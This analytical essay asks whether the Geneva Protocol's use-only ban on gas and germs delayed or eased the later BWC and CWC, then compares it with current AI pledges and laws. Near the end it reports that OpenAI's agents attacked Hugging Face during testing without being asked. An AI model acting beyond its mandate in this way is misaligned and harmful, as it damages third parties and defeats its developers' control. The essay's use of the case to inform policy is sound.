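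The Protocol's gaps were also useful because they gave reformers a list of things to fix. A British working paper of August 1968 listed six, including the reservations and the freedom to manufacture. It also objected that the word "bacteriological" did not cover every microbe. Nonproliferation eLearning's *The norm against biological weapons* attributes the BWC to a growing feeling that the Protocol was inadequate because it let states hold biological weapons "just in case".

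The Protocol also gave the UN a legal basis for investigating alleged attacks, but investigations still needed political support. In the summer of 1967 Britain's foreign secretary, George Brown, asked other governments whether they would raise Egypt's gas attacks in Yemen at the UN. He reported that all of them believed they had "compelling reasons of national interest" for not taking the lead. The conclusive investigations of the 1980s helped show that a use ban was not enough, but most of the important Soviet concessions on the CWC had other causes.

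### How it may have caused delay

The best evidence for delay comes from the talks between the wars. Most governments wanted to keep the right to answer gas with gas. As SIPRI points out, someone therefore had to be allowed to make it, so a complete production ban contradicted a right that many members had just put in writing. The same problem remained sixty years later, when France and then the United States wanted to keep some chemical weapons until late in the destruction period. In May 1991 the United States decided to give up retaliating with chemical weapons, and negotiators finished the CWC within sixteen months.

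It is less clear that the Protocol led governments to keep gas for retaliation. Armies had answered gas with gas since 1915, and SIPRI traces the policy of retaliation to that experience and to older military habits. The United States held stocks for retaliation without having joined the Protocol. Germany, which the Versailles treaty barred from having gas, was among the few countries at the disarmament conference that opposed any retaliation in kind and wanted other collective penalties. Each country's position followed from the weapons it held. The reservations to the Protocol probably made the stocks easier to defend in public, but governments would have wanted them anyway.

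The other version of the argument holds that the use ban eased public pressure for a production ban. Many delegates in 1925 felt that they could not go home without condemning gas, and a one-page ban on its use was enough to meet that need. If it also satisfied the public, interest in a production ban should have dropped in the years just after the signing. We can roughly test this against the record of the talks.

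### How many years had active talks?

There are 67 full calendar years between the signing of the Protocol in 1925 and the signing of the CWC in 1993. The number of active years among them depends on what one counts as a talk:

| What counts as an active year | Active years | Total | Idle years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments had a production ban in draft and were working towards a final text | 1933, 1969–71, 1984–92 | 13 | 54 |
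| Governments held sustained talks about a production ban | 1926–30, 1932–33, 1968–92 | 32 | 35 |
| As above, plus years when general disarmament plans included these weapons | 1926–30, 1932–33, 1959–92 | 41 | 26 |

The middle row is the most useful because the top row leaves out long discussions that never reached the drafting stage, and the bottom row includes years when diplomats argued mostly about missiles and bombers. By the middle measure, governments were talking for a little under half of the time.

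The idle years do not fit the idea that the Protocol made governments complacent, because seven of the first eight years after 1925 were active. From 1926 to 1930 a League commission was preparing the general disarmament conference, and according to SIPRI it discussed extending the Protocol to production "at great length". The public also remained interested. Women's organisations delivered petitions with several million signatures when the conference opened in February 1932. That June President Herbert Hoover proposed abolishing the most offensive weapons, including chemical ones.

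The talks stopped after 1933, and 34 of the 35 idle years came in a row. For the first twelve, governments were preparing for a world war or fighting one. For the other 22, they gave most of their attention to nuclear weapons, and SIPRI considers this the main reason for low interest in chemical and biological weapons in the early post-war years. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium notes that more than fifty years passed before negotiations on a much fuller treaty began at the UN's disarmament conference. This is correct for that forum, but it can give the impression that governments were satisfied with the Protocol for half a century.

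### Did anyone cite the Protocol as a reason to stop?

In 1967 Malta called the Protocol outdated and asked the UN to consider revising or replacing it. Hungary answered that states should enforce the Protocol rather than update it, and the Soviet Union objected "categorically" to any revision because it might weaken the existing ban. Neither Malta's proposal nor a rival Hungarian one came to a vote. The next year the Soviet delegate at Geneva said that states should first make sure everyone observed the Protocol, and that ending manufacture could be the next measure.

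This was an argument for waiting, and it protected the Soviet government, which enjoyed criticising the United States for not having joined the Protocol. But in September 1969, less than two years after rejecting Malta's idea, the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a ban on making and possessing both kinds of weapon.

Britain provides the clearest example. In July 1968 its representative rejected the view that universal membership of the Protocol would be enough, which suggests that some people held it. Yet he took a similar position on chemical warfare, where, in SIPRI's summary, he thought one must "rest content for the moment with the Geneva Protocol". The working paper that followed gave the real obstacles, which were the military value of gas and the lack of a workable way to check a ban. The Protocol made it more comfortable to put off dealing with gas, but the British would probably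 have done so anyway.

Several countries worried more about the new treaty on biological weapons. France warned that if chemical weapons were left out, a solution for them might be "postponed indefinitely". In July 1970 Morocco suggested a compromise, a single treaty banning both kinds of weapon. The biological half would take effect at once, and the chemical half would follow when members had agreed on verification, within a fixed period. The BWC contained only an open-ended promise to negotiate on chemical weapons. A deadline would probably not have made much difference, because the Soviet Union did not accept mandatory inspections until 1987.

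### Inspections and rivalry

Grunden and Tuovinen suggest that deterrence and technical limits explain much of the restraint that people credit to the Protocol. Other factors may also explain much of the timing of the fuller bans. The Protocol treated gas and germs alike, so it cannot explain why the BWC opened for signature almost 21 years before the CWC. A better explanation is that armies valued gas more than germs and that governments insisted on inspections for the chemical ban but not the biological one.

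Inspecting chemical factories was hard with or without the Protocol. In the early 1930s experts considered several alternatives to inspection. A central office could have collected trade statistics and asked governments to explain suspicious figures, or the world's chemical companies could have formed a cartel to police each other. The experts concluded that inspectors could check factories in theory but not in practice. Business people apparently had more faith in the cartel than politicians did.

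Governments' views on inspection also changed with their political situation. In 1928 the Soviet Union proposed an international commission to supervise a ban on preparing for chemical warfare. Four years later the United States argued that only national governments could check compliance. After 1945 they swapped positions, with the United States demanding international inspection and the Soviet Union insisting on national means of checking. By then a different country had more to hide and more to fear from its rival, though the Protocol itself had not changed.

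Inspections and rivalry therefore explain the timing better than the Protocol does. They explain less well why gas and germs were eventually banned completely. Incendiary weapons, which are designed to start fires, are a useful comparison. The Protocol did not mention them, but in 1926 Yugoslavia, then called the Kingdom of the Serbs, Croats and Slovenes, proposed adding them to the planned ban, and the British draft of 1933 covered all three types. Air forces burned down cities with incendiaries in the Second World War, and states have still agreed only to restrict their use, in a 1980 protocol that does not limit production.

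In 1933, governments tried to abolish chemical, biological and incendiary weapons together. Chemical and biological weapons, whose use was banned in 1925, have since received production bans, while incendiaries have not. This suggests that the use ban may have helped, but a single comparison is weak evidence. Incendiaries were also more useful to air forces than gas was, and that alone could explain the difference. Price and Tannenwald would reply that armies found gas less useful partly because the stigma had kept them from building it into their plans.

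### Could the special conference have done better?

The Military Committee of 1925 wanted to leave gas and germ warfare to a special conference, but the delegates dropped that plan and adopted the Protocol instead. If the conference would have led to a ban on production, the world lost a great deal by getting the quick pledge in its place.

A special conference probably would not have produced a ban on making these weapons, because the proposals for it were about use and trade. Poland's draft asked governments to authorise delegates to work towards "the absolute prohibition of the use" of gas and germs. The rapporteurs' June version added exports and the problem of such warfare "in general". Neither made a ban on production a goal. De Marinis had hoped that the Soviet Union would attend a special conference, but the Soviet Union joined the Protocol within three years without one.

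Wider agreements of the period also mostly failed. The arms trade conventions of 1919 and 1925 never took effect, and the disarmament conference collapsed. SIPRI counts only two exceptions between the wars, the disarmament imposed on Germany and the naval limits of 1922 and 1930. The preparatory commission of 1926 to 1930 was fairly close to what a special conference would have been. It had between 21 and 32 members, including the United States and the Soviet Union, which did not belong to the League, and it could not agree on production.

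Holding out for a production ban in 1925 would more likely have left the world with neither ban than with a fuller one. The US Senate sent even the use ban back to committee in December 1926, and the same opponents would have had a stronger argument against a treaty that closed American gas plants. A better result is still conceivable in the calmer late 1920s. SIPRI thinks that the British proposals of 1933, combined with a softer American attitude to collective security, might have improved the disarmament conference's chances if they had come a year earlier.

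### Other treaties built in steps

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could not agree on how many inspections a ban on underground tests would need, so they left underground tests legal. Fear of radioactive fallout had driven much of the public protest, which faded when the three countries moved their tests underground. In the preamble they promised to seek an end to all tests, but nuclear powers carried out well over a thousand more. A full ban opened for signature in 1996, 33 years later, and is still not in force. It needs ratification by 44 specific states, and nine are missing, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Around 1970, critics of the separate treaty on biological weapons were already citing the 1963 ban as a warning.

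The ozone treaties went much faster. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed states to research and to sharing information, without requiring them to cut any chemical. The Montreal Protocol set binding cuts in September 1987, and later amendments turned these into a phase-out. The delegates at Vienna had already asked for talks on a further agreement and named 1987 as a target. Scientists published their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole two months after the Vienna signing, and manufacturers expected to be able to sell substitutes.

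Landmines fall in between. Rules agreed in October 1980 limited how armies could lay mines, but did not restrict production or cover most civil wars, where mines later did much of their harm. In May 1996 governments tightened the rules but again stopped short of a ban, because they were working by consensus. Canada then invited willing countries to negotiate separately, and they signed a complete ban in December 1997, 17 years after the first rules. The United States, Russia and China have never joined it. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave, because they feared a Russian attack.

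Three examples can't establish a general rule, and each first step reflected what states were willing to accept at the time. But a promise to go further seems to have had little effect by itself, since both the 1963 test ban and the BWC contained one. Governments moved quickly on ozone because they had a target date and could replace the chemicals at a tolerable cost. The chemical weapons talks resembled the nuclear talks more until the late 1980s, when the Soviet Union accepted inspectors and the American armed forces decided they could do without gas.

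### Starting wide or starting deep

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, 1996) measures a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty can have excellent compliance simply because it requires little. The Geneva Protocol's clause on bacteriological weapons was very shallow in 1925, when few soldiers expected to use such weapons, so most members' compliance for decades is weak evidence that the clause restrained them.

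*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by the same three authors, compares two ways of building an agreement. If everyone joins at the start, the reluctant members help to set the rules and keep them weak. If the keenest states begin alone, they can set strict rules and admit others later. A latecomer must accept the existing rules or stay out, so it may accept terms that it would have voted against as a founder. On this theory, instead of starting with the Protocol, a few committed countries should have given up making gas and waited for others to follow.

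The delegates of 1925 had already seen why it is difficult to start a weapons ban with a small group of states. Admiral de Souza e Silva of Brazil pointed out that if one powerful country stayed outside a treaty, producers that kept to its restrictions would be in a dangerous position. States that form a small trade agreement usually gain something straight away, whereas states that disarm alone may become weaker than their rivals. West Germany promised on its own in 1954 not to make chemical or biological weapons, which it could do largely because NATO protected it, but no major power followed its example. The landmine ban better fits the theory that small, strict agreements attract more members, probably because most of its founders did not depend on mines for their survival.

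Michael Gilligan's *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) challenged the idea that a treaty with more members must require less of them. It showed that this trade-off arises when every member has to adopt the same policy. If a treaty can require more of some states than of others, reluctant members need not weaken the commitments of willing ones. The Montreal Protocol did this by giving developing countries an extra ten years to cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals.

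The Geneva Protocol's reservations also allowed different levels of commitment, but states could use them only to promise less than the text required. A version closer to Gilligan's idea would have included an optional second part on production for states that were ready. A few countries without chemical industries might have signed that part, but the main producers would have had little reason to.

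### An illustration of the trade-off

Suppose a narrow pledge reduces the harm from a weapon each year but delays the full ban. How much harm must the pledge prevent to be worthwhile? The figures in this example are invented, except for the 67 years.

Assume that the weapon injures 100 people a year until a full ban ends the harm completely. Without a pledge, the expected wait is 50 years, so 5,000 people are injured. With a pledge, the wait is 67 years. If the pledge had no effect on use, 6,700 people would be injured. To get back to 5,000, it has to lower the yearly number to about 75. In general, the pledge breaks even when it cuts yearly harm by

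1 − (wait without the pledge ÷ wait with the pledge) = 1 − 50/67 ≈ 25 per cent.

The result changes with the length of the delay:

| Expected wait with the pledge | Cut in yearly harm needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 50 years or less | None |
| 55 years | 9 per cent |
| 67 years | 25 per cent |
| 100 years | 50 per cent |

Nobody knows how long the fuller bans would have taken without the Protocol. The record of the talks gives little reason to think that a chemical weapons ban would have come within 50 years. If the Protocol helped to restart negotiations in the 1960s, it may not have delayed the fuller bans at all, or may have brought them closer.

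The sum also spreads harm evenly across the years, but gas injured people mostly in a few wars. Counted from 1925, a wait of 50 years ends in 1975 and a wait of 67 years ends in 1992, so neither ban on production arrives before the Second World War. The pledge can save lives in every war before 1975, while the delay adds only the harm done between 1975 and 1992. Those years included Iraq's chemical attacks on Iran and on Halabja. An earlier ban would have prevented them only if Iraq had joined and obeyed it, and Iraq was already breaking the Protocol.

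Suppose, again for illustration, that a gas war after 1939 would have killed as many people as gas did in the First World War, about 90,000, and that the Protocol lowered the chance of such a war by ten percentage points. The Protocol would then have saved an expected 9,000 lives. Common estimates for Halabja are 3,200 to 5,000 deaths, and the Iranian victims would have to be added. Under these assumptions, a fairly small effect on one large war could make up for many or all of the deaths from a long delay.

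The calculation leaves out other factors. A longer wait means more years in which accidents like the one at Bari can happen, and larger stocks to destroy. A full ban does not stop all harm either, since Syria used chemical weapons after it joined the CWC in 2013. An average wait also leaves out the possibility that the full ban never comes, as may yet happen with nuclear testing. If a pledge changes the chance of that even slightly, the effect could matter more than the 17 years.

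## Which AI pledges resemble the Geneva Protocol?

The Protocol restricted use but not production, and few AI pledges by governments and companies do the same. Some cover development, and others only commit the parties to talks or internal checks. The table compares them with the Protocol in date order, ending with the European Union's AI Act as an example of binding law.

| Pledge | Act limited | Who has to keep it | What releases them | How others can check | Further agreement promised |
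|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Use in war | Member states, towards each other | Gas or germ use by an enemy or its ally, under many reservations | No procedure | No |
| Declaration on military AI, 2023 | None, only guidelines | More than 50 states, without legal force | Nothing stated | No procedure | More talks |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Development and deployment above limits each company sets | 20 companies, voluntarily | Nothing stated, but companies can rewrite their limits | Published safety frameworks | No |
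| US–China nuclear statement, November 2024 | Use: letting AI decide on a nuclear attack | Two governments, without legal force | Nothing stated | No procedure | No |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Development of dangerous models | One company | Lack of a significant lead over competitors | The company's own risk reports | No |
| US–China AI dialogue, September 2026 | None | Two governments | Not applicable | Planned channel for reporting incidents | More talks |
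| White House accord, September 2026 | None, only internal controls | Six companies, voluntarily | Nothing stated | Outside auditor for each company | Laws mentioned as a possibility |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Use: letting AI authorise military operations | Two governments, with no published text | Nothing stated | No procedure | "Joint guardrails", not yet defined |
| Autonomous weapons talks, November 2026 | None yet | Nobody yet | Undecided | Undecided | Yes, but perhaps not a binding one |
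| EU AI Act, banned practices | Sale and use | Suppliers and users in the EU, except for military purposes | Exceptions written into the law | Regulators and fines | Yearly review of the list |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Sale, through conditions | Developers that supply the EU | Lighter duties for some open models | European Commission and fines | Periodic review |

### Human control of nuclear weapons

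The closest match to the Geneva Protocol is a statement Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary echoed the point. Like the Protocol, the promise covers one act without restricting the technology. Both countries can still build any AI system they like and use AI to detect missiles or plan a strike, as long as people control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

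In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, stressed that the United States and China had never made this statement before. It was new mainly for China, because the United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022. No government was openly planning to let a computer start a nuclear war, so the promise required little change, much like the 1925 clause on bacteriological weapons.

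A pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launches would be harder to enforce than the Protocol, even informally. Soldiers under a gas attack know that the enemy has used gas, but the victims of a nuclear attack could not tell whether an officer or a program had ordered it. Retaliation in kind would not work either, because a country would not punish its enemy by giving a computer control of its own nuclear weapons.

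Competition could still weaken the promise. A government that thinks its rival makes decisions faster with AI has a reason to rely on AI more itself. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, sees this motive in China's military, which he says wants AI in order to act faster than its adversaries. He warned in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

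Neither country supported a broader version at the UN. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, and RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* lists China among the abstentions. The votes suggest that neither Washington nor Beijing wanted the wider rule, but they did not cancel the promise the two presidents made in Lima, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

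Xi and Donald Trump appeared to go further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement would cover far more than nuclear weapons.

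The content of this understanding is uncertain, because VOA found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. Bessent spoke of "any military decisions", but he also said that AI should not independently authorise major military operations, which would leave minor ones open. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi wanted AI always to remain under human control, with no specific mention of the armed forces. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Shenzhen understanding has no agreed text, and even the 1925 Protocol, which had one, led to decades of argument about tear gas because its French and English versions differed by one word.

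### The talks on autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human approval. Governments have discussed limits on such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts incendiary weapons and landmines.

The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a decision to negotiate binding rules. Around 100 countries had supported such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, so one objection would have been enough to block the decision, whereas the Protocol bound each state as it ratified.

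The members did give a group of government experts two years to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The Secretary-General had wanted one finished by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, who also chairs the working group on the BWC, complained that the technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

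Support for negotiations is broad. In November 2025, a General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution that looked towards future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The ICRC counted 163 states behind a similar call in October 2026. But these votes are not binding, and the opponents include countries with some of the most advanced armed forces.

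The experts have agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on its legal status. They have spent much of their time on definitions, which the 1925 delegates left out of the Protocol. SIPRI reports that in 2025 China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons. The experts also debated the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment".

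A rule from the experts that limits only how armies use these weapons would be the nearest equivalent to the Protocol. The ICRC wants to go further, banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricting both the development and the use of others. Even a simple use ban would be harder to police than the ban on gas. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information often doesn't show how far humans were involved in an attack. A drone strike can look the same from the ground whether a pilot or a program chose the target.

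### Guidelines and talks between governments

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The endorsing states agreed to test military AI throughout its life, train the people who use it, review new weapons for legality, and be able to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. The original version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the revised one left this out.

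The declaration resembles the Protocol less than its title suggests, since it forbids no particular use of AI and has no legal force. An army can follow all its guidelines and still use AI for almost any lawful military purpose. Great-power support for this kind of text has since weakened. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries endorsed a set of principles, and the United States and China did not.

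The AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is not a pledge about use. The official accounts in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, another meeting in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng held the first session during trade talks that month, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

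The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details about what these would contain or when the governments would negotiate them.

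The incident channel could fill a gap that the Protocol left. In 1944 and 1945, commanders had to improvise ways of telling the enemy that a release of gas was an accident, if they told the enemy at all. An American or Chinese AI agent that breaks into the other country's computers could similarly be mistaken for a deliberate attack, and the technology analyst Paul Triolo gives such a break-in as a likely reason for an alert in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He points out that both governments would need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (17 November 2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

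### What AI companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not do so.

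On paper this pledge goes much further than the Protocol, because it covers development. But each company sets its own limits and judges whether it has reached them. Compliance was also uneven. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and finished it in August 2025. That month sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without detailed safety information. Google replied that it was keeping them, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

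Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a similar promise in 2023 to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Its new policy of 24 February 2026 weakened this promise. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Admiral de Souza e Silva made much the same point about disarmament in 1925.

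This release clause looks like the reservations of 1925, but a rival can trigger it far more easily. Britain's reservation freed Britain only after an enemy or an enemy's ally had used gas or germs. Anthropic's condition depends on how close its competitors are, even if they have done nothing dangerous. If governments had joined the Protocol on similar terms, a country could have used gas first because its neighbour's chemical industry was nearly as advanced as its own. In a close race the condition for pausing may never be met, and Anthropic itself judges how large its lead is.

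OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a clause much closer to the British reservation. It lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce the decision publicly. Another developer's release is fairly easy to see, as a gas attack was, although outsiders may not be able to judge its safeguards.

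### The White House accord

Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Like the Protocol, it fits on one page, but the two have little else in common. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make chemical weapons, and to prevent the models from hacking into other systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an outside auditor are to check these controls and report to a board committee.

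No company that signed Trump's "super intelligence" accord promised to withhold a dangerous model or avoid any particular use of AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Microsoft's head and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The accord provides for outside audits, which the Protocol never had, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method. The companies will meet to develop shared standards, which recalls the 1930s idea that the world's chemical firms could police each other. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws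 or regulations". This is weaker than the promise of further talks in Article IX of the BWC.

### Bans and duties in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains both kinds of rule. Since February 2025 it has banned practices including social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, and software that infers employees' emotions at work, with some exceptions. From 2 December 2026 it also bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse.

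These bans resemble the Protocol because they apply when somebody sells or uses a system. The Act does not cover research and development before that point. Unlike the Protocol, the Act has regulators, who can fine a company up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whereas the Protocol covers only war.

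The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025, apply regardless of what customers do with a model. Like chlorine, these models are dual-use, since the same one can help a student or an attacker. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act identifies mainly by the computing used in training, must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and impose fines. These disclosure and oversight rules are closer to the CWC's declarations and inspections than to the Protocol, but a developer that meets the conditions can build models as powerful as it likes.

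## Would narrow AI pledges shorten or lengthen the path to fuller limits?

Researchers, campaigners and company heads disagree about this partly because they mean different things by fuller limits. Some want a ban on building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Others, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, want to slow development without stopping it. A pledge that leads sooner to a slowdown may look like a delay to people who want a ban.

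### The case that they shorten it

On 22 September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign asked governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits for AI by the end of 2026. Its press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), warned of engineered pandemics and large-scale disinformation. The limits would cover how developers build AI as well as how people use it, according to CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026*. The campaign wants governments to build on existing agreements and companies' voluntary commitments, and to enforce them. On this view, governments could use narrow pledges as the basis for a treaty.

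The Protocol's history supports this. The 1925 delegates needed only five days because they could copy the Washington treaty. That treaty had never taken effect, so even a failed agreement can leave a useful text behind. But governments are about to miss the campaign's deadline. At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November 2026, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

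Amodei expects promises to spread between companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with other governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its rivals. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants voluntary standards to develop alongside laws because laws take time.

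OpenAI promised within days to do the same. The White House accord, with an outside auditor for each company, followed seventeen days after the essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, attributes such effects to competition for staff and customers. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them.

The promise spread quickly but was harder to keep. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises the companies for admitting evaluators but finds that they have not given the evaluators full employee-like access, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Worries about trade secrets also weakened the inspection plans of 1919 and 2001.

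Narrow agreements can also give rivals shared terms and a reason to keep talking. In September 2026 the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This is a very small achievement, since neither government has defined which systems the term covers.

A pledge also gives critics something to cite when a government or company breaks it. Hungary cited the Protocol over Vietnam in 1966, and British parliamentarians cited the Seoul commitments against Google in 2025. Hungary's complaint led to a debate that helped produce the BWC, but the complaint about Google has had no comparable result.

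Regular exchanges might also help by changing how dangerous a rival thinks AI is. In The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?* by the policy writer Aditya Sinha describes a mathematical model of a race between two AI powers. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the other country races to catch up. The country behind stops racing when it comes to expect more harm from a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. If that is right, an American report to China about a dangerous incident could do more for a future agreement than another export control. The model is theoretical, though, and a government might suspect its rival of exaggerating the danger.

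### The case that they lengthen it

In June 2026 Amodei published an essay alongside a legislative proposal on testing advanced models. Alex Amadori of the campaign group ControlAI replied that it did not address catastrophic risks, because the world needs to restrict the development of powerful AI, not its deployment. A rule on deployment lets a company build a more dangerous model as long as the company doesn't release it.

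When Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay, he thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Such a company would resemble a country that joined the Protocol and kept a stockpile of gas without using it.

Governments can also make a narrow promise while speeding up the rest of their work on AI. Bessent told CNBC that the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions would not affect competition over AI, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times. He added that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

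A pledge may reduce the demand for law by reassuring the public. The Paris appeal of 9 November 2026 might do this. In it, seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, promised to report known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions. So far, though, there is little sign that such promises have reduced calls for law. Within two months of signing the White House accord, Amodei asked for legislation that included speed limits on AI development. Governments also kept discussing a production ban in most of the years just after 1925.

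The argument about rivals is stronger. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies already let them relax some promises in response to competitors' actions. If a pledge contains such a clause, one company's departure can release the others, so each has a reason to prepare for a departure. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes intense pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, warned that a badly designed scheme could make things worse.

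Both sides can point to real events, but the evidence covers little more than a year. Pledges that put evaluators inside companies seem more likely to shorten the path to fuller limits than pledges that cover only release, since any fuller limit will need people who know how to inspect a laboratory. The Protocol is a weaker guide here than it first appears, because AI differs from gas in several ways.

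### Where the comparison with gas breaks down

A ban on using mustard gas covered its main danger, because the gas does its intended harm when an army fires it, though unfired gas also killed people after the air raid on Bari. Some AI harms, however, can happen before a developer releases anything. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. Nobody had asked them to, and a pledge about how customers or armies may use AI would not have applied.

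Using AI can also help produce more advanced AI. Firing gas depletes an army's stock, but a company that uses its model for AI research may soon have a better model. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) expected companies to have a strong motive to automate their own work in this way. By September 2026, Amodei had written that AI systems across the industry were starting to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.

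For this reason, a narrow rule could restrict more with AI than it did with gas. A ban on letting AI systems design their successors without human supervision would restrict one use of AI, but it would also slow the production of new systems. The speed limits in Amodei's November proposal are aimed at this process. No rule on the use of gas could have slowed gas production so directly.

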